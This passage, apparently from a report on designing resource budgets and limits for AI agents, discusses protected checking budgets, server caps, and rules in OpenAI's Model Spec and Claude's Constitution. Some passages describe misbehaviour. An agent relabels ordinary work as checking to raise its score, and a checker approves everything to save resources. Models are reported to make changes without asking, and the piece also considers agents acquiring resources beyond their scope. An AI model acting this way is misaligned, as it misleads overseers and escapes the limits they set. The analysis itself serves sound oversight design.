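A protected budget also gives an agent an incentive to relabel its work. Suppose the agent skips the check, as in Plan B, but records 4 of its 6 units of ordinary work as checking. Only 2 units now count against it, so it scores 98. To prevent this, somebody other than the agent has to decide what qualifies as a check, or a separate system has to do the checking. That resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's suggestion of splitting a job between two workers. The separation fails if the checking system has its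 own resource penalty, because it can then save resources by approving everything.

The budget should depend on what the checks prevent. The first check is worth up to 20 units and takes only 4. A second check that took another 4 units and lowered the chance of losing 500 units from 1% to 0.5% would save only 2.5 units on average, so it wouldn't be worthwhile. An agent that loses nothing by using its whole budget may still run the second check, so a generous budget wastes some resources. That waste is limited and easy to see, unlike the loss from an underfunded check.

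In the closest experiment, Abdelaziz and colleagues tested a tool-call budget with slack, which generally did better than a flat budget. But the agent could use the free calls for anything, and the tasks measured success rather than the prevention of rare failures. For language models that refuse dangerous requests, a developer could exempt reasoning about possible harm from a length penalty. Another option is to choose training examples that are both shorter and better, as Zeng and colleagues did.

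### Limits on what an agent may acquire

Designers who worry about an agent gaining power can limit the resources it acquires without penalizing it for the resources it uses. Suppose a service needs 8 servers on an ordinary day and 12 during a surge. An agent penalized for each server has a reason to give up the 4 that are usually idle, even though the service needs them during a surge. A limit of 12 with no penalty lets the agent keep those 4 but stops it from acquiring more.

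OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, barred them from accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources as a goal in itself. Models could consider acquiring resources only as a means of carrying out legitimate instructions. They also needed explicit authorization for high-risk activities, including acquiring resources and creating subagents.

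The same rules required an agent and its user to agree on a scope, meaning what the agent may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. OpenAI suggested recording this in a form with fields for permitted tools, a deadline and a maximum cost, so that the platform could enforce it. Any subagent or outside contractor had to work within the same scope and obey a request to stop. If the agent couldn't finish within the limits, it had to ask to extend them instead of exceeding them.

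These rules did encourage some frugality. OpenAI listed spending money, delegating work and even generating tokens among the side effects that an agent should limit. But it also recommended backups and trial runs before irreversible actions, both of which use more resources, and told models to ask users how they wanted to balance cost, speed and quality. Unlike a resource penalty, the rules don't set a fixed number of saved tokens that would justify skipping a backup. A model trained to follow them could still give too much weight to saving resources.

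OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version is organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the two versions similar overall but notes two relevant changes. Under the new version, models must not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, which addresses the subagent loophole. Users can also override the rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could do before. A user who wants a job to use fewer resources could therefore waive that rule even when the side effects fall on someone else, unless a higher rule forbids those effects.

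*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and character that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and is central to their training. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A rule against creating subagents without permission is easy to check against a log. Good character might lead an agent to consider a burden that no rule mentions, such as an afternoon of a reviewer's time, but it would be harder for an auditor to tell when the agent had fallen short. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and has some specialized models that don't fully fit it.

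Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents intend. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, for example, models often responded to ambiguous requests by making changes without asking, despite their instructions. A written limit is therefore more reliable when the agent also has no way to break it. A developer can give the agent a payment card with a fixed balance and an account that can't rent more than 12 servers.

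These controls can still miss resources that nobody thought to list, such as a borrowed password or a favour from another agent. They also have to cover agents jointly, since ten agents allowed 12 servers each can hold 120 in total. A shared ledger like Sterling's would catch this, provided every agent has to go through it.
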